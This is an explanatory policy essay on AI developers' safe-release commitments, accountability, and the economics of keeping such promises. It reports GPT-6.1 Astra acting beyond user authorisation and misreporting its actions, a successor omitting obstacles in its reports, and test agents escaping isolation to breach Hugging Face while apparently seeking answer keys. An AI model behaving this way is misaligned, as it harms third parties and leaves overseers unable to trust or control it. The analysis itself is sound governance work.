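# Holding generative AI companies to their promises of safe release

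## What the companies have promised, and what it means to hold them to it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. It relies on a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts its training data well. GPT-2, a language model that the American company OpenAI presented in 2019, was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. But it could also answer questions, translate and summarise in a rudimentary way, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

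A model's developer is the company that trains it. The developer picks the data, runs the tests and decides whether anyone outside the company can use the model. Far more companies build products on models that somebody else trained, and they have little say over what those models can do. The largest developers have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and hold back a model whose risks they cannot reduce. Such promises are called safe-release commitments, and they cover what a developer will do before it releases a model or as a condition of releasing it. Most of them concern frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

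Release means making a model available outside the company, and how a developer does it determines how much control it keeps. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, add filters, close an account or withdraw the model. If the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, people can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In a staged release, the developer starts with a smaller version or a small group of testers, watches what happens, and then decides whether to go further.

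Developers disagree about whether to make model weights downloadable. According to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, advocates of open release argue that it makes developers easier to hold to account and lets many outsiders look for flaws. Advocates of structured access, where the developer controls who uses the model and how, worry about misuse. Ee and O'Brien add that both camps have business reasons for their view.

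Developers also train, test and use unreleased models internally, and hardly any of the early promises were written with this use in mind.

### The promises, from GPT-2 to Seoul and Beijing

In February 2019 OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Many researchers disliked the decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the fast.ai website, made a case for releasing the model but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so.

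Six months later OpenAI had released a version with 774 million parameters and planned to release the full version, with 1,558 million, within a few months. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that university partners were studying how extremists might use the model, what biases it had, and whether statistical tests could detect its output. OpenAI would use their findings in its next release decision. OpenAI knew of five groups that had already replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and two graduate students with no background in language modelling had managed a replication in August. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already in circulation. The staged release gave OpenAI time to study its own model but could not prevent others from building equivalents. OpenAI had also designed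 the procedure itself and could have dropped it at any time.

Promises to a government came in 2023. On 21 July the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There are eight, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* gives them in a version from September of that year. The first is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model or try to get harmful help out of it. It covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the capacity of a model to copy itself, and harms to society such as discrimination. The companies also promise to:

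- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect the weights of unreleased models against theft and leaks;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and pictures;
- publish reports on what each significant new model can do and where it fails;
- give priority to research on risks to society;
- build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

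The companies intend all this to last until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force.

That list does not cover what a company should do after a bad test result. Ee and O'Brien found nothing in the commitments on how red-team findings should affect the decision to release a model, whether senior managers must see them first, or how a company should decide whether to publish a model's weights. As written, the eight commitments would allow a company to test a model, find it dangerous, publish that finding in a report, and release the model anyway.

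The Seoul commitments of May 2024 closed that gap, at least on paper. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), a company promises to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how it arrived at them. It also promises to describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

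None of the White House promises went that far. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only where appropriate, and decides whether a model has crossed them. The signatories also promise to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the models and the company's adherence to its own rules. A company that involves none of them can keep this promise by saying so.

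The signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which capabilities count as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. When METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compared the existing frameworks in August 2024, there were three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists the dangers they address: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that replicate on their own, and models that automate AI research. The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards. If tests show that a model is close to being able to give real help to somebody making a biological weapon, for example, the developer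 must protect the model's weights against more skilled thieves and stop users from getting that help. The frameworks also set conditions for halting deployment and development if the developer cannot do this.

The three frameworks typically call for testing during training, before deployment and afterwards, but METR found only "intentions to explore" outside checks such as third-party oversight. Developers have since revised the frameworks, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has attached legal duties to them.

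Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign at Seoul. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, made their own pledge, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* of the China AI Industry Alliance (2024). They promise to appoint a leader and a team for safety, red-team models before each release or update, protect training and user data, secure their infrastructure, tell the public what their models can and cannot do, and research newer risks such as those of AI agents. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that the pledge closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. The two pledges also came to share more signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows new signatories on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) named the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai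 among them, along with Nvidia and Magic AI.

One large difference is that the Chinese companies promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines" but never promise to stop. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI. He also points to a link to government that the Seoul signatories lack. The alliance behind the Chinese pledge takes guidance from China's industry ministry, and an earlier pledge that grew out of its working groups, in 2019 and 2020, laid foundations for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Chinese promise about release is weaker on paper, but it has much closer ties to a body that can turn promises into law.

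### Accountability in the narrow sense

All these promises are voluntary, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Whether anybody can hold a company to one of them depends on what "hold" means. A heading in the Seoul text describes companies as "accountable" for safe development, but in the paragraph beneath it they promise only to assign internal roles and resources for keeping their own commitments.

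Scholars of public administration use the word "accountability" more strictly. Mark Bovens of Utrecht University thought the term had become so agreeable that it resembled "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether an organisation is accountable at all. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional body or even a journalist, but the actor must answer to somebody in particular.

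For Bovens, the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely supplying information, though some scholars treat reporting and debate as sufficient. No one has to suffer a penalty for the relationship to count as accountability. He defines consequences broadly, to include fines, criminal penalties, a ruined public image and a forum's power to block a decision. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to act.

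A test for safe-release commitments follows from this, with four elements: a standard, evidence, a forum and a consequence. Bovens does not list the standard separately, but nobody can judge without one, and he calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed written norms. For a developer, the standard may be a promise, a safety framework or a statute. Evidence corresponds to the actor's duty to inform and explain. It is of little use if the developer alone chooses what to disclose, so the forum's right to ask questions is very important. The forum has to be a body that the company is obliged to answer, and the consequence has to be something the company wants to avoid.

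Bovens wrote about European public institutions, so his scheme fits private companies imperfectly. A minister answers to parliament because parliament delegated power to the minister, whereas nobody delegated to OpenAI the power to release a language model. But his scheme does not require delegation, since courts also judge people to whom they never gave any authority. He also allows for "horizontal" accountability, in which an organisation accounts to interest groups or the public because it feels morally bound to. He doubts that this always counts as full accountability, because the power to judge and sanction is often missing. Between required and voluntary accountability he places a "diagonal" kind, in which auditors and inspectors have few powers of their own but report to a minister or parliament that does have them. Much of the current argument over AI auditors is about whether anyone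 with such powers backs them.

Transparency, responsibility and legal liability are easy to confuse with accountability. A developer is being transparent when it publishes a system card, the report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that comes out with the model, but publishing one doesn't make it answer to anyone in particular. Bovens regards openness as a precondition for accountability, since a forum needs information, but a specific body must then scrutinise the actor. Responsibility, in its everyday sense, is an actor's willingness to behave with care. A company can behave responsibly when nobody is able to question it, and close supervision doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Legal liability is narrower than either, because it is only one kind of consequence from one kind of forum: a court can order a company to pay or to change its conduct. A developer may be liable for harm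 that it never promised to prevent, and breaking a promise doesn't always make it liable.

Bovens also separates accountability from control. A government that ordered a developer in advance to withhold a model would be controlling the developer, with no explanation or judgement involved. Accountability concerns past conduct. It can still influence decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing weights, because people who expect to explain themselves later tend to adjust what they do beforehand. For irreversible releases, most of the value of accountability comes from this earlier effect.

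### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model that it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). According to Jain, it did not reliably stay within what a user had authorised, and it did not report well enough on the work it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions.

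The model had improved in another respect, becoming less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and respecting limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe. OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regression.

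OpenAI made a real sacrifice when it gave up a launch because of its own test results, and it said so one day before its annual developer conference. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from British academics, who mostly approved. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's found it "peculiar" that anyone should debate the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford called the news great, but added that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

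OpenAI's decision was responsible and fairly open, but it falls short of accountability by Bovens's definition, so Barez had reason to hesitate. The standard was OpenAI's own, and Barez noted that the company had not publicly defined its terms. The evidence came from internal tests, which the public knew about from a company statement and press reports. No outside body had set the standard or could have ordered OpenAI to apply it. The press could count as a forum, since Bovens includes journalists as possible forums and bad publicity as a possible consequence, and OpenAI did explain itself to reporters. But it explained a decision it had already made, in its own terms, and reporters could not compel it to release the test results.

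OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. According to the system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. This does not prove that OpenAI lowered its bar, since the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the new model may have done much better than GPT-6.1, and the company disclosed the weakness itself. But outsiders cannot tell whether the bar was lowered without the September test results and the exact bar that OpenAI applied to them, and the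 system card alone gives nobody the right to demand either.

### A break-in during a test

Two months before it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI lost control of models in a test. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that somebody had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI said its own models had done it, as reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

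In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described a routine internal evaluation of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The company had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' true abilities, and ran the test in an environment isolated from the internet. The models worked as agents, able to take many steps on their own towards a goal. They got around the isolation and broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face. An internal research model carried out much of the activity, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI described the actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

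Hugging Face's investigators similarly believed that the agent was looking for the test's reference solutions, and they recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. By Hugging Face's account, the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to such tests. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI had missed, and failed to act on, several signs in the weeks before the episode that its models were escaping their test environments.

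It is hard to name a promise about release that OpenAI broke here, because the break-in did not result from a release. The White House commitment on red-teaming applies to "all major public releases", and the research model was not one. OpenAI was doing roughly what that commitment calls for, since the damage came from a test for dangerous cyber abilities. The White House promise on unreleased models is about protecting their weights from leaks and theft, not protecting outsiders from the models.

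The Seoul text goes further by covering development as well as deployment. However, a company promises to stop only if it concludes that it cannot keep the risk below a threshold it set itself. Jain's statement on GPT-6.1, which Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* relays from CNBC, shows that OpenAI gave more weight to safety at release. Jain said the company wants development to be safe inside its walls too, but "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". That priority makes sense if the danger begins when the public gets access, but less sense for agents that can reach other companies' systems from inside a test. OpenAI later decided on its own to pause training of its most capable systems and, as Bloomberg reported, to resume only after cutting off the models' internet access.

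California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company failed to provide proper safeguards and oversight during testing, and that the Hugging Face breach was "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). No court has tested the allegations. In its August account, OpenAI had called the breach a "warning shot" and said it was tightening isolation, internet access and monitoring. Bonta is suing under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which are general rules that apply whether or not a company has released a model. He is asking for an injunction and civil penalties.

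In the complaint, California also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told the state's investigators of more than 80. International Business Times UK points out that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. If both figures are right, officials with the power to ask questions learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had chosen to make public.

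## Why the companies that build the models are asked to help govern them

California's investigators could ask OpenAI how often it had lost control of its agents, but they needed OpenAI for the answer. Governments that want to oversee frontier models constantly depend on developers in this way. So far they have mostly responded by involving developers in the oversight. At the Seoul summit, for example, they left the companies to set their own thresholds and judge their own models.

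The case for involving developers starts with the harm a release can do to people who had no part in the decision. The developer knows things about its model that outsiders cannot learn without its help, and it can prevent some harms more cheaply than anyone else. But it will take too little care unprompted, because part of the benefit goes to other people. Governments should therefore give developers reasons to take part in governance. Taking part also gives a company influence over the rules, so governments should hold it to its promises.

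### People who had no part in the decision

A developer that releases a model makes a choice for many people who are not its customers. Someone who loses savings in an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to any terms of service. The same reasoning applies when a developer uses a model internally, since Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have pointed out that withholding a model affects outsiders too. In an essay quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they argued that the future is safer if power is "broadly distributed" and more people can help build defences against AI-driven disruption. They compared this to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving.

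They have a point, since a model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. But their comparison also supports outside rules, because governments built the roads, wrote the traffic laws and made seat belts compulsory. The people who gain from a release may not be the ones it harms, so a net benefit would not settle who should decide.

### What the developer knows

A developer can see the training data, the unreleased versions of a model, the failed tests and the logs of what its agents did, while an outsider using a hosted model sees mainly its answers.

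Lawmakers may lock in bad policies if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait, according to Ziosi et al. (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and lets government bodies check their claims.

That arrangement failed to produce a report in July 2026. Constantin (2026), citing Politico, writes in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI disclosed its part voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later.

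Some people doubt that governments will need developers' help for much longer, because governments are building their own expertise. OpenAI has vouched for some of that expertise. In August 2025 its head of global affairs told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that national frameworks had the capacity for testing "that a state simply cannot do" (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He named the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European Union's code of practice, and mentioned tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. Government specialists may well know more than the developer about the risks these tests cover.

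But an institute can only test a model it has access to. A government can hire people with the developers' skills, but it can get information about particular models only if the developer shares it or a law compels the developer to. State recommendations published in California in November 2026 would create such a power. Licensed verification organisations would get sufficient access to the models and pass unredacted findings to regulators, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Such a law would greatly weaken the case for relying on developers' goodwill.

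The skilled people also move between the AI companies and the groups that help govern them. Of the contributors to Ziosi's report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic and Dean Ball has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen has gone to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

### Who can prevent a harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to make the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it if it happens. Lawyers call this party the cheapest or least-cost avoider, and it need not be the party most to blame. Making it pay gives it a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accident.

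For agents that break out of a test, the least-cost avoider is almost certainly the developer. It can isolate one test environment, whereas any company connected to the internet might otherwise have to defend itself against the agents. The precaution is not cheap, but Calabresi's test only requires that the alternatives cost more. OpenAI said that its stronger safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

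Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of its easy ways to prevent harm, and everyone else has to do that work.

Responsibility for many harms is harder to assign. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI policy pays too much attention to models and too little to the settings in which people use them. It draws a comparison with Hurricane Katrina, after which the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, although the deaths had also resulted from weak public services and crumbling infrastructure. In the essay's chatbot example, developers train models to refuse certain requests, but users hold very long conversations that weaken the effect of this training. Developers often lack the expertise needed to reduce such harms. The essay recommends that they bring in outside experts, and that organisations deploying AI assess the risks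 of their own uses.

The objection is right about a large class of harms, but Calabresi's test can accommodate it because the test applies to each harm separately. A hospital is better placed than a developer to notice that its doctors trust a diagnostic tool too much, while the developer is better placed to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon or to protect the weights from thieves. The developer also cannot use terms of service to pass every other risk to its users. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites carmakers, who must allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even where a contract forbids it.

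Taken alone, Calabresi's argument supports making developers pay for harm rather than asking for their advice. If a government could measure every harm and make the company pay for it, it could leave the choice of safeguards to the company. This would not work for the largest harms. California law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in theft or property damage, from a single event, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Governments therefore also want to set rules about precautions in advance, and they need some of the developers' knowledge to write them.

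### Why developers would take too little care

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected damage, of which the developer would have borne only $5 million. Society gains $40 million, but the developer loses $5 million. More generally, if c is the cost of the safeguard, B the expected damage it prevents and s the developer's share of that damage, the safeguard is worth having when B is greater than c. A developer that considers only its own finances will pay for it when sB is greater than c. It therefore has no financial reason to pay for safeguards that cost between sB and B, even though they are worth having.

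Developers have other reasons to be careful. They want to keep their customers and reputation, and many of their employees care about safety. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had planned to launch it. These reasons raise the developer's effective share of B, but probably not to the whole of it when the damage could be very large and fall mostly on strangers. How close it gets depends on competition and penalties.

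Good intentions may not be enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who study private regulation and conclude that even sincere firms are unlikely to write standards that serve common interests, because firms lack independence and mostly represent people with an economic stake in them. The essay also cites Kenneth Bamberger's finding that the routines that make a company efficient can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants. OpenAI's missed warnings before the July break-in would fit that finding, though they do not prove it.

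### Influence over the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an interest group shapes regulation to benefit itself rather than the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make it more likely: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, many of whom work for AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption, and that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies could also capture a regulator, because AI threatens their incomes.

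Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, thirteen named advocacy and nine named information management. Interviews like these show what informed people suspect and how they think influence works, but not how often it succeeds.

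*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for one of these channels in public records. The study collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 AI-related rule proposals and requests for information from American federal agencies, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups 2.3 times as many. This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies were flooding regulators with technical material. Businesses cited mostly websites, and when they cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed.

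Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of capture through information. But they counted citations, not influence, and left out reports that commenters had attached to their submissions. Companies can also lobby in private. In 2025, critics of SB 53 made their case more in the office of its author, state senator Scott Wiener, than in public, according to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* in Transformer. They complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

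Lobbying seems to have had some effect on that bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that it grew weaker after the technology industry lobbied. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models in internal use, a change that matters for the July break-in. Developers now give the state confidential summaries instead. The analysis does not attribute the change to any company. It lists Anthropic as a supporter of the bill and several business associations as opponents, so the industry was divided.

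Capture can also take the form of rules too strict for smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that extra monitoring duties could give established developers a "moat", because newer companies would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it warned Newsom that early-stage teams often cannot absorb such costs. A size threshold avoids much of this problem. SB 53's main duties fall on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a new company would face them only after growing very large, unless lawmakers lowered the threshold.

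Developers are unelected, and setting a threshold doesn't change that. In a November announcement carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom proposes that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards. The state can still ask developers for advice, as long as someone else decides. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* traces important parts of SB 53 to an expert group that the governor had convened. The law also directs a state department to recommend updates every year with input from many kinds of stakeholder, according to the Governor of California's (2025) signing announcement. Developers can supply evidence through such a process without controlling the result.

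### Who else could stop or delay a release

Leverage is the practical power to change whether and how a developer releases a model. Besides governments and the developer's own managers, at least five groups have some leverage.

| Group | What it could withhold | What weakens its position |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Computing capacity to train and run models | They earn money from the models' use, and some own shares in developers or train models themselves |
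| Chip suppliers | The next generation of chips | They sell the chips long before anyone knows what a given model can do |
| Large customers, including governments | Contracts and renewals | They see the product but rarely the internal test results |
| Investors | Money at the next funding round | A delayed release can lower the value of shares they already hold |
| Skilled staff | Their work, and their willingness to stay | They have to act together, and many own shares in the company |

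Money gives investors a lot of potential power over AI companies. The Los Angeles Times cites an August 2026 report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital during the year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. But delaying a release would reduce investors' returns, at least in the short run. Cloud providers have similar conflicts of interest. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three rent out the computers that run such models.

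Staff are unusual in having both leverage and inside knowledge. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within days. They acted to reinstate him, not to enforce a safety promise, but the episode shows how quickly a developer can give way to people it cannot replace. Legal protection for employees who speak up would make their knowledge more useful to outsiders.

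None of these groups has a duty to protect the public from a dangerous model. They could support a regulator or make a promise harder to break, but they are poor substitutes for a forum that the developer must answer to.

### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026, a month after it admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin notes that OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

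Press reports presented this as a reversal, which is only partly right. OpenAI did oppose SB 1047, an earlier and tougher California bill, in August 2024. Wiener replied, in a press release preserved by Longterm Wiki, that the bill only asked developers to formalise safety evaluations they had already promised to perform. OpenAI's August 2025 letter was less direct. In it, Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have left SB 53 with little independent force over companies that signed, but the letter never mentions the bill. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* therefore calls the new position a change of emphasis, but Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the company lobbied against the legislation.

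The argument from expertise fits the request quite well. OpenAI had just learned from the break-in at Hugging Face that a model can do damage before release, and it identified a real gap in the law. Self-interest fits too. OpenAI was already paying for stronger safeguards, so a legal duty would have cost it less than it would have cost competitors that had not started. It also had reason to look responsible after the break-in. And the request came ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August (Mondaq, *California's 2026 Legislative Session Wraps*, 2026), which left lawmakers little time to act on it.

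Motives are hard to establish from outside, and a company can have both kinds, so it is more useful to ask what a disinterested expert would have added. Tran and colleagues use the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between an "issue advocate", who uses evidence to narrow the choice to a preferred policy, and an "honest broker", who widens the range of options. By that standard OpenAI was an issue advocate, because it proposed particular amendments that suited its own recent experience and did not set out stricter alternatives.

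Newsom had asked four experts from outside the developers to advise on the recommendations he released in November. Like OpenAI's request, the recommendations call for rules that cover training and testing, but they go much further. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists mandatory tests by independent auditors, state licences for those auditors, a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents in place of 15 days, limits on using AI to design AI, and a power for the state to shut down a dangerous model. The agreement on training and testing suggests that OpenAI's advice on those points was sound. Its request left out independent checks and state powers over the company, as one would expect from self-interest.

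A company's conduct under existing rules is also evidence. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, and might have violated SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is correct, OpenAI was asking for new duties while failing to meet some it already had.

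Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly to put incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. If a bill includes the independent tests and state powers that OpenAI left out of its August request, the company's position on that bill will be better evidence of its motives than the request was.

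## When it pays a company to keep its promise

Outsiders can rarely establish a company's motives, but they can estimate when keeping a promise is in its financial interest. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) often reason from the simplest case, a company that cares only about profit. They find this assumption implausible but use it as a kind of worst case. Other motives mostly push companies towards more care, so if a purely profit-seeking company would keep a promise, a better company probably would too.

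### The basic condition

Such a company keeps its promise when

G < qF + L

where G is what it would gain by breaking the promise, q is the chance that somebody detects the breach and makes the company pay, F is the penalty, and L is the loss it expects from a damaged reputation, departing staff and lost customers.

OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows as a fine for one violation, in about 26 minutes. The European Union's AI Act usually caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of annual turnover, which would be about $600 million, or 11 days of revenue. These comparisons are only illustrative, because annualised revenue extrapolates from a short recent period, whereas a regulator would look at a full year's turnover, and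 neither figure is profit.

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $100 million by skipping tests it had promised to run and releasing a model a month early. If the fine is $1 million, the developer will skip the tests even if it is certain to be caught, unless it also expects to lose more than $99 million in other ways, such as through customers and staff leaving. If the fine is $600 million, it will run the tests as long as the chance of having to pay is above one in six. If the chance is one in ten, the expected fine is $60 million, so the developer will run the tests only if it expects to lose more than $40 million in other ways.

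Customers cannot punish a company for breaking a promise if they never hear about it. Askell and colleagues doubt that customers can judge the safety of a complex model before they buy it. Customers could wait to see what goes wrong after release, but they and everyone else would be exposed to the model's risks in the meantime. Employees are more likely to know about a broken promise, so a company may lose staff over one that its customers never notice.

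An order to suspend a model can cost a company much more than a fine. If a court order cut off a tenth of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion a year for 30 days, the company would lose about $164 million, or 164 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

G, on the other side of the condition, includes whatever the company saves by omitting a safeguard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that applied to all of a developer's work, a rival without the monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing power. The new safety requirements also slow the company's releases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

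### Adding a rival

Much of the gain from breaking a promise comes from getting ahead of competitors. The first company to release a new kind of model may win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch, and it can secure scarce chips, data and staff. Askell and colleagues caution that being first is not always an advantage, because a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Where the benefit of coming later is large, companies have little reason to race.

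Suppose two developers, A and B, have made the same safety promise. The table shows A's profit in millions of dollars, and B's profits are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are invented, but the game has the same structure as the general one in Askell and colleagues' paper.

| What the companies do | A's profit with no penalty | A's profit with an expected penalty of $150 million for breaking the promise |
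|---|---|---|
| Both keep it | 300 | 300 |
| A keeps it, B breaks it | 0 | 0 |
| A breaks it, B keeps it | 400 | 250 |
| Both break it | 200 | 50 |

With no penalty, the two companies face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A earns more by breaking its promise whatever B does. It earns 400 instead of 300 if B keeps its promise, and 200 instead of 0 if B breaks it. B faces the same choice, so both break their promises and earn 200 each, although each would earn 300 if both kept them.

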